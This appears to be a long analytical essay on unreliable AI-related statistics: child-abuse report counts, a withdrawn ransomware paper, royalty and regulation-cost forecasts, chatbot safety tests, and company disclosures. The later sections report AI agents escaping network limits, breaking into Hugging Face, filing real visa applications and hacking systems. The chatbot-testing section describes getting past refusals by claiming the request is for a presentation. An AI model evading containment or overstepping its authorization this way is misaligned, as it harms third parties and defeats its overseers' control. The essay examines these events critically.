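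In September NCMEC published its own half-year count in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). Reports linked to AI had risen from 6,835 to 440,419, and a senior official said the post's statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". NCMEC did not break this total down, but it is smaller than the 455,000 that the Times had attributed to Amazon and OpenAI alone, so the two counts can't have measured the same thing.

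The following January, Bloomberg reporters found that Amazon had been scanning data from outside sources, such as the open web, before using it to train AI models (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, 2026). The company compared the files with a database of known abuse images of real children and reported any matches. Amazon said that none of its 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. If so, at least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports did not involve AI-generated images.

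The misunderstanding began with NCMEC's form, which has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC and found that companies ticked the box for different reasons. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a tick could mean a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, an old image that a user had uploaded to an AI tool, or an old image in training data. Although companies can explain the tick in a text box, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained almost no detail and did not include the file. But NCMEC had known about the ambiguity since at least February 2025, five months before the headlines.

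Even the description "old images of real children" was wrong for nearly all of Amazon's reports. Scanning tools of this kind reduce each image to a short code and search the database for similar codes. Amazon deliberately chose a loose matching threshold, which catches cropped or recolored copies but also flags innocent pictures. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the company's staff later reviewed 1,098,047 flagged files, confirmed abuse material in 4,376, and judged the other 99.60 percent to be false positives. Amazon then retracted 1,093,671 reports. If the same proportion held in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports that made the news concerned real abuse material.

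A tool can be quite accurate and still produce a pile of false alarms like this one. Amazon gives the number of files it scanned only as "billions". Suppose it was two billion:

**1,093,671 false alarms / 2,000,000,000 files = about 1 in 1,800**

The tool would then have correctly passed more than 99.9 percent of innocent files. But abuse images are so rare in the data that the innocent files it wrongly flagged still outnumber the abuse images it found by 250 to one. The 99.60 percent figure also comes from Amazon's review of its own files, and Amazon has an interest in a low count of abuse images in its training data. An outsider could check the figure by examining a random sample of the retracted reports.

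The legal incentives all favored filing too many reports. Companies that knowingly fail to report face fines, which Congress raised in 2024, but no law specifies what a report must contain, so even an empty one meets the duty. Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out the lack of content requirements in a letter to NCMEC that quoted NCMEC's own earlier report.

It is harder to find a party that gained from the confusion. NCMEC relies on government and industry money, and an alarming count helps to justify its budget. Amazon helps fund it, gives it millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing credits and has a seat on its board. Even so, the head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that Amazon was an "outlier" whose reports were of no use to investigators. The misreading also hurt Amazon by making it look as if its models were producing large numbers of abuse images.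 Amazon had told NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not be actionable, meaning they would lack the detail police need to pursue them, according to a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Yet when the Times asked for comment in 2025, Amazon only pointed to material on its website, perhaps because a fuller answer would have meant announcing that it had found hundreds of thousands of apparent abuse images in its training data.

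The Times published a correction the next day, which is quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The Times now said that the 485,000 included attempts to make such material as well as finished images, which was still wrong about most of them. Techdirt also says that governments proposed laws and allocated resources because of the number, but it gives no example of such spending. The Senate bill would have had a reasonable case without the number, because Stanford researchers had already found more than 3,000 likely abuse images in a data set used to train many image generators, and the bill would have encouraged developers to screen their training data. Amazon's number came from this kind of screening, so the bill could have set off another surge if other companies had done the same.

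### What the other reports show

People who corrected the error then understated the volume of AI-related reports. The head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that such reports from sources other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, and Techdirt agreed that the true volume was low. Two months later NCMEC published a breakdown showing hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports from those other sources. NCMEC has since revised the breakdown on its web page *Generative AI (GAI)*, where every figure in the table is a minimum.

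| What the 2025 reports concerned | As of March 2026 | As of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,100,000 | Removed |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users using AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
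| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to classify | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Sum of the rows | 1,430,000 | 397,000 |
| Total that NCMEC stated | 1,500,000 | 400,000 |

Amazon accounted for about 73 percent of the original total. The March rows fall about 70,000 short of that total, and by August the group that NCMEC could not classify had grown by about the same number. That group is now half of what remains. In June 2026, more than three years after NCMEC started counting reports with a "generative AI nexus", US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask it what the term means.

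NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the rows and says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. That is 12 percent of the original 1.5 million and about 45 percent of the revised total. Four-fifths of the 182,000 come from the row about engaging with or altering a file. If "engage" covers uploading an existing abuse image to an AI tool that then refuses to process it, many of these reports concern serious crimes involving real images of real children, but no new AI image. The row that most clearly matches the July 2025 headlines, on users who made or possessed AI-generated material, has about 7,000 reports.

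Growth is also hard to judge. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, roughly six times the 2024 total of 67,000. But NCMEC has not removed Amazon's reports from the 2024 total, and Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 that year, by Pfefferkorn's figures. If all of those had the AI box ticked, the other reports grew about elevenfold, from 36,000 to 400,000. Some of this growth may come from companies reporting more rather than from more abuse. xAI, which makes Grok, filed over 135,000 reports of all kinds in 2025. If it ticked the AI box on every one, it would account for a third of the 400,000.

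NCMEC recognizes that a change in reporting can look like a change in crime. Online companies filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. In September 2025, it did not warn that the AI figures might also reflect a change in reporting, although one company had filed most of the AI reports.

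Better evidence comes from people who looked at the images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had labeled just over 11,000. They failed to mark most of the AI images they sent, and they ticked a box about AI on more than a million reports that contained none. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts investigate child sexual abuse material, identified two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Its analysts may have searched harder in the second year, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

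NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimized with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. The offenders were often people in the child's own life. This count is a minimum, because it includes only children who have been identified. The much larger figure of 1.5 million counts reports rather than children. One child's image can generate thousands of reports, and one report can concern many children. AI-generated abuse of children is real and appears to be growing fast, but no one can work out its extent from the number of reports.

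### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet

McGregor had hoped that companies, which know their systems far better than any reporter does, would add their own incidents to a shared record. Eight years on they have not, and he blames the risk of lawsuits. A person who sues a company for damages has to show harm, and a company that keeps a frank written record of the harms its AI has caused may have to hand that record over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending.

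McGregor thinks companies keep "incident analogues" instead, such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, where some of the same events appear but aren't labeled as harms. He advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. That could well make products safer, but it would also leave the public record as thin as it is now and give injured users less evidence to use in court. McGregor is helping Arcadia Impact design such a system, so he has a stake in the remedy as well as in the data.

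His explanation fits the models of disclosure, in which companies measure less when they would have to hand over the results. But his post cites no survey of companies or internal documents, and the timing fits his explanation poorly. He says courts have only recently begun to treat digital services as products that can be defective, yet companies were already keeping their incidents to themselves in 2020. They may have expected the lawsuits, and they may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as embarrassment, cost and the lack of any duty to report beyond a few laws on the most serious incidents.

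The abuse reports provide a partial test, because the law penalizes companies that fail to report. Companies filed 21 million reports of all kinds in 2025, so the prospect of creating a record does not stop them from reporting when they have to. Liability might explain why some of the reports contained so little information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC says an Amazon representative told it that the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. A company might design its systems this way to limit its liability or to scan billions of files cheaply.

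In January 2026 Amazon said that it didn't have the data for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the files. Senator Grassley wrote to the company on April 8. Two weeks later Amazon (2026) replied that it had given NCMEC web addresses, where available, for the abuse images it had confirmed. Amazon could therefore provide at least some of the missing information once a senator asked for it. Grassley had also written to seven other companies, and by August NCMEC reported that all eight had improved (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, 2026). Amazon now has people check the matches before it files them, and Snapchat includes more of the chat history.

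Nothing in that account, which comes from Grassley's own office and credits his efforts, suggests that the companies' risk of being sued fell between April and August. If liability had been the main obstacle, a stern letter should not have moved them so quickly, so inattention and the wish to avoid bad publicity probably mattered as well. However, most CyberTipline reports are about crimes by users. An AI company that had to describe how its own chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide would have far more to lose in court, so McGregor's explanation is more plausible in such cases.

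A fairer test would compare what companies record with and without legal protection. The 2025 Senate bill would have allowed this comparison by offering limited protection from liability to developers who screened their training data according to official guidance. If fear of lawsuits had been holding developers back, those who had never scanned their data should then have started scanning it and reporting what they found. McGregor would have governments start with security incidents, because companies already share software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. A public record that started there would at first contain mostly attacks on AI systems, which companies want to stop anyway, and would include injuries to users only later, if at all.

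## Statistics and tests produced by parties with a stake

Interested parties often produce their own numbers where public records are sparse. Security companies count attacks, trade bodies forecast losses, technology groups estimate what a law would cost, and child-safety groups test chatbots. Some of these numbers fail basic arithmetic checks, while others pass but measure something much narrower than the headline suggests.

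### Four ransomware attacks in five

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of 2,811 ransomware attacks to groups that use AI. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal an organization's files and demand payment. Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

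The paper counted every attack by gangs it listed as "AI-enabled", without checking each attack for signs of AI. If a gang had once used a chatbot to polish an email, all of its attacks that year could count as AI attacks. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who tracks such gangs for a living, objected that the paper never explained how it decided that a gang used AI, and that many of the gangs it named did not. The paper's table of AI-enabled gangs gives one footnote per gang. Akira is credited with 314 attacks in 2024, but its footnote leads to a page whose title is a forecast for the following year, describing the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

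The denominator is worse. The authors call 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events in 2023 and 2024. But it is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 alone by ten gangs, which a later table presents as the top ten "AI-associated" ransomware groups. Eight of the ten account for 2,272 attacks. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for 539 and are missing from the paper's list of AI users:

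**2,272 / (2,272 + 539) = 80.83 percent**

The calculation leaves out all attacks by gangs outside the ten in the table. If all ten were associated with AI, as the table's title indicates, the share should have been 100 percent. If only FunkSec counted, the one gang whose footnote leads to a report with "AI-powered ransomware" in its title, the share would be 74 out of 2,811, or 2.6 percent. According to the paper, the top ten gangs carried out almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks. On that basis, the same eight gangs would account for about 65 percent of attacks, but there would still be no evidence that AI played a part in any particular attack.

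Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, called the paper "almost complete nonsense", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported. He pointed out that the authors treat Emotet, malware he described as long gone, as driven by AI. They also present WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as AI-powered. Hutchins complained that several gangs in the paper had disbanded before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. Including those gangs is embarrassing for the authors but doesn't affect the percentage, because they appear only as illustrations and all ten gangs in the count were active in 2024.

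Beaumont also alleged that the paper concealed a conflict of interest. The title page discloses that two authors worked for Safe Security. According to Techzine, two MIT professors also sat on the company's board and the company was funding the collaboration, but the main text mentions neither fact. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, citing a post on Safe Security's own website.

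The claim grew stronger as it spread. In the body of the paper, the attacks came from "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the executive summary, AI "drives" 80 percent of attacks. The MIT group then announced in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80 percent of attacks "are now powered by AI", and its founder, Stuart Madnick, repeated the figure at the group's own conference. In the trade press, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data", and TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

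MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025. Siegel told critics that an updated version was on its way, and that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The published paper had claimed much more. No revision seems to have followed. The group's newsletter for the quarter of the withdrawal mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version, and the newsletter for the second quarter of 2026 doesn't mention a new version either. But in January 2026 the group and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project that will, among other things, try to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). The paper had needed a way to do this before it could count AI-driven attacks. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*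 points out that TechRadar covered the scandal without mentioning that it had run the original claim.

Researchers with no security product to sell have found much less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little evidence that AI had widely disrupted the technical side of cybercrime, though it had helped with bot accounts, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the underground forum Dread, looked at more than 1,000 events at the stages where criminals carry out a fraud and extract the proceeds, and found that only 8 involved AI. Both studies could miss AI use that criminals don't post about. The first also left out organized crime groups and governments, so it may have missed some of the most capable ransomware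 gangs.

AI may also have become more important to extortion since 2024. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes gangs that use AI to gain leverage over victims, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls AI a turning point for cybersecurity. Even if Siegel's general warning turns out to be right, the 80.83 percent figure would still reflect which eight gangs were on a list.

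### A quarter of musicians' income

CISAC is an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters, composers, screenwriters and other creators. In December 2024 it published a forecast it had commissioned from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) reports that generative AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenues and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenues at risk by 2028. The losses would total €22 billion over five years. Dubbing and subtitle translators would be hit hardest, with 56 percent of their revenue at risk.

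CISAC's director general, Gadi Oron, said openly that it had commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring" to AI companies. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) describes the firm's view as independent and objective, and rests on market data, workshops and about 50 interviews, including some with technology companies. But the firm also says that it built and validated its assumptions with the royalty societies and CISAC's own team, who represented those who stood to lose from generative AI. A forecast depends mostly on its assumptions. PMP Strategy had to assume how much AI music people would listen to in 2028 and how much of it would replace human music, and neither figure could be looked up in 2024.

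The 24 percent is easy to misread as a pay cut. CISAC defines it as revenue at risk "compared to a no Gen AI situation", so the comparison is with a 2028 in which generative AI doesn't exist. The annual loss in music is €4 billion, which implies that creators would otherwise have earned about €16.7 billion. Whether they would end up poorer than they are now depends on how fast their income would have grown:

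| Growth without AI, 2023 to 2028 | Income in 2028 without AI (2023 = 100) | After losing 24 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 |
| 5% a year | 128 | 97 |
| 7% a year | 140 | 107 |

With growth of 7 percent a year, creators could lose the full 24 percent and still earn more than in 2023. They would still have a grievance, because they would have earned more without AI. But the forecast will be very hard to check, because nobody can observe what 2028 would have been like without AI. Creators' royalties worldwide have since risen to €13.97 billion, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). The forecast allows for growth, so this rise doesn't refute it, and a fall would not have confirmed it.

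PMP Strategy projected that AI services in music and audiovisual would earn €9 billion a year by 2028. CISAC's release went further than the study, describing these revenues as "derived directly from the unlicensed reproduction of creators' works". But the study describes Jen AI, a music service trained on licensed catalogues, and Genario, a screenwriting service that pays for a license from a French authors' society. Some of the €9 billion would presumably go to companies like these, and whether the others need a license is a question for courts and legislatures.

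The forecast also fits the proposed remedy poorly. CISAC asked policymakers for transparency about training data and for payment when AI companies train on creators' work. It blames the losses on unpaid training and competition from AI-made works. A license fee would compensate for the training, but a fully licensed song generator could still replace a composer of background music, and the 24 percent comes from estimates of that kind of substitution. CISAC stresses that the losses assume an "unchanged regulatory framework", but its release doesn't estimate losses under a changed one, so a legislator can't tell how much of the €22 billion the proposed rules would save.

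CISAC meant the number for use in politics. Its president, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, welcomed the study as a guide for legislators around the world, and CISAC suggested that the estimates of AI companies' revenue could be used to calculate what those companies should pay. In Britain, Directors UK's *CISAC publishes global study on the impact of generative AI* (2024) relayed the 21 percent figure to film and television directors within a day. A Brazilian political news site, Congresso em Foco, was hosting a copy of the study in June 2026, a year and a half after its release.

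### What a law would cost

Technology groups have also produced alarming forecasts about the cost of regulation. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* by Benjamin Mueller. The AI Act was then a draft European Union law with strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mueller estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. He also estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

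Mueller took his main inputs from a study that the European Commission commissioned from a team including the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study put the cost of compliance at up to 17 percent of a company's investment in a high-risk system, but Mueller applied that percentage to AI spending in general. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent was meant for companies that had none of the required procedures in place, and that the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If 10 percent of spending went on such systems, Mueller's method would give about €3 billion instead of €31 billion.

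The €400,000 figure was also a worst case. Most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking products. This is a one-time cost, and makers of medical devices, for example, usually have such a system already. A small software firm might not, so the figure could be roughly right for some businesses and far too high for others.

CEPS was defending its own work, and the Commission, which had paid for it, wanted its law to pass. The Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent was a guess, made before anyone knew which systems the final text would cover. The dispute was still more productive than the one over ransomware, because Mueller had shown where his numbers came from and his critics could find the step they disagreed with. Neither side's cost figure could show whether the law was worth having without an estimate of the value of preventing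 the harms.

### Adults posing as children

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, so advocacy groups don't need a company's permission or its files. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on online platforms, tested ChatGPT for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the researchers could often get an answer by adding that the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also collected 1,200 responses to 60 prompts and scored 53 percent of the responses as harmful.

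ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, and the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, tested Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classified 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation or encouragement of addiction. The total includes both easy and difficult judgments. Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that starts a sexual role-play with a child's account, but reasonable people could disagree about when a character's begging a user to stay counts as manipulation.

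Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested companion chatbots with Stanford researchers the same year. It concluded that the risk was unacceptable for anyone under 18, but did not publish a rate. It was also sponsoring a California bill to restrict such chatbots for minors, which the governor vetoed that October.

A single transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen. If a company claims that its chatbot never gives a child instructions for hiding an eating disorder, one example refutes the claim, whoever found it and for whatever reason. The 53 percent is a different kind of evidence. It is the share of harmful answers to 60 questions that CCDH chose because they were dangerous, and asking each question about 20 times makes the sample large in answers but not in questions. How often real teenagers get such answers depends on how often they ask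 such questions:

**harmful answers per million messages = 1,000,000 × share of messages like the test prompts × 0.53**

There would be 53 harmful answers per million messages if one message in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, and 5,300 if one in 100 did. CCDH's test can't establish which figure is closer, and real teenagers may also phrase their questions differently or give up after a refusal. The ParentsTogether rate has the same limitation, because it describes conversations by adults who were trying to get harmful responses.

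Advocates can reasonably reply that the missing failure rate is in the companies' logs, which outsiders can't search, so a company that dismisses a test as unrepresentative is often the only party that could show what is representative. Even a low rate may not be very reassuring. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can fail rarely and still fail many children, and a single bad answer may seriously harm a suicidal 13-year-old.

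Tests like these are better suited to comparing models, since each model can be given the same prompts. When CCDH did this with 120 prompts in October 2025, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, gave 63 harmful responses and the older GPT-4o gave 52, which CCDH presented as a step backward. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test. OpenAI replied that CCDH had used GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had missed improvements made that month. Both objections concern what CCDH tested, not whether the model gave the answers.

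Such results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, so the 669 interactions come from a service the company no longer officially offers to children. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the ban works.

### Questions that sorted these numbers

Asking who paid would not have sorted these numbers, because every sponsor had a stake, including the European Commission. It was a reason to look harder. Four other questions found the actual faults:

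1. **What does one unit of the count consist of?** Siegel and colleagues counted attacks by gangs on a list and reported them as attacks driven by AI. The checkbox behind the 1.5 million child-abuse reports caused the same kind of confusion. CCDH's unit, a response to a known prompt, is much clearer, though someone still has to decide which responses are harmful.
2. **What is in the denominator, and who chose it?** Ten selected gangs can't stand for all ransomware, and 60 dangerous prompts can't stand for everything teenagers type. The difference is that CCDH's readers could see that the prompts were selected, while the ransomware paper called its ten gangs the total.
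3. **What is the comparison?** Losses measured against a world without AI say little about whether creators will earn less than today. A law's cost means more when the same estimate leaves out what companies already do.
4. **Could an opponent redo it?** CEPS could trace Mueller's 17 percent to its source, and OpenAI could run CCDH's prompts. Hutchins could say only that he had tracked some of the same gangs and seen no AI, because the paper gave him no evidence about individual attacks to examine.

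## What AI companies publish and withhold about their own systems

OpenAI's usage logs show how often ChatGPT gives real teenagers harmful answers, but CCDH's researchers had no access to them. A company that runs an AI system also has its internal test results, and it works with models months before anyone outside can try them.

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes its abilities, test results and known faults. They also publish reports on criminals and governments they have caught misusing their products, and occasionally statistics about users. The companies choose what to include in all of these. Lawsuits and whistleblowers bring out other material, which is chosen by the companies' opponents.

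Courts can order AI companies to hand over chat logs. In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, to The New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in 10,000 contained dangerous advice, the sample would include about 2,000 examples. But the publishers' lawyers wanted evidence of copied articles, and court confidentiality rules keep them from sharing the conversations with anyone studying harm to users.

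### A million users a week

In October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, OpenAI released estimates that no outsider could have produced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent. Another 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The post gives only percentages, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users:

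**800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent**

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the estimates a lot, and that its detection system raises some false alarms. The post doesn't give the system's error rates, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low. If 0.05 percent of users were really planning suicide, a system that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of everyone else would flag 0.15 percent of users, and nearly three in four of those flags would be false alarms. A system with no false alarms that missed half of the real cases would also flag 0.15 percent if the true rate were 0.3 percent.

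The estimates also count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Anyone trying to learn how many people it harmed would at least need to know how often it answered them badly. OpenAI said that a recent update had cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65 percent in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rate before or after the update. A 65 percent cut could take the rate from 20 percent to 7, or from 2 percent to 0.7. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant answer a week, there would still be 84,000 bad answers a week in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

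OpenAI published compliance rates for test conversations it had selected for their difficulty. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with only 27 percent for the version released in August. The lower score is embarrassing for a model that had been ChatGPT's default, but it also makes the update look good. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI found a smaller improvement, 39 percent fewer undesirable answers, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of their ratings.

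Outsiders could not check any of this against real conversations. OpenAI published the results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than three weeks after the update had reached users.

### What happens before release

OpenAI's most awkward disclosures have been about unreleased models. On September 20, 2026, it was training an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network's filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the work was safe enough to do, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

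That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's changes. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported the new rules alongside a timeline of the incident. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Its new control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order, which accounted for most of the delay in September. OpenAI says that jobs now also stop automatically when its monitoring detects internet access. If that works reliably, it would matter more than the faster cutoff.

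The chatbot's operator may have a record of the agent's questions, but OpenAI is the public's only source for the response times, the new controls and the pause itself. Pausing the training of its best models for 11 days was presumably expensive, which is some reason to believe the company took the problem seriously. However, nobody outside the company could confirm how much of the work had stopped.

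An earlier incident was easier to check because the victim had its own records. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, which it had been testing on hacking problems, and it admitted this publicly a day later.

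OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it had not been hiding it. Jackson and Ford (2026) recount in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. The disclosure models assume that a company understands what it has measured, but OpenAI had the warning signs in its records and failed to recognize them for weeks.

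Hugging Face published its account of the break-in on July 29, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report, published four weeks later, included no code and left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Readers would need those instructions to judge how far they had encouraged the break-in. OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about this.

OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days to investigate an incident involving AI agents. METR, the evaluation group that employed two of them, took no payment (METR, 2026). The researchers could not use the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. Jackson and Ford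 objected that OpenAI had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. One of the three researchers wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" when they received much fuller data near the end, so an outside review that stopped a few days earlier might have reached the wrong conclusions.

The public learned little about the incident through reporting laws. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

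Other companies made similar admissions that year. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one from Anthropic, which had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and its systems were never compromised. Like Hugging Face, the department could check the company's account against its own records.

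A company that discloses an incident usually gives the first account of its cause. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) says that when Meta reported in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system, it attributed the incident to a setup error by an independent testing company. That may well be true, but the testing company has an interest in giving a different account.

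In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a standing disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. Six reports are more than most companies have offered, but readers can't tell how many such incidents OpenAI had seen or whether these six were typical.

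### Research that stayed inside

Employees who think their company is wrongly withholding information can go to outsiders, at some risk. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that in an open letter the three denied mishandling anything sensitive and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI holds the evidence that would settle the dispute. Even if the company was right about all three, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, and the public would learn less.

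In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic downsides and that at least two employees had left as a result. One was the economist Tom Cunningham. *Openai Archive* (Bonifield, 2025) quotes Wired's sources as saying that his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as "a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". OpenAI told Wired that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for the results of the AI it puts into the world.

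These accounts are compatible. A company can publish more economic research overall and still hold back the most pessimistic papers. It can also reject a pessimistic paper because the work is poor. A list of the studies the team began, including the unpublished ones, would let outsiders check whether pessimistic studies were less likely to be published.

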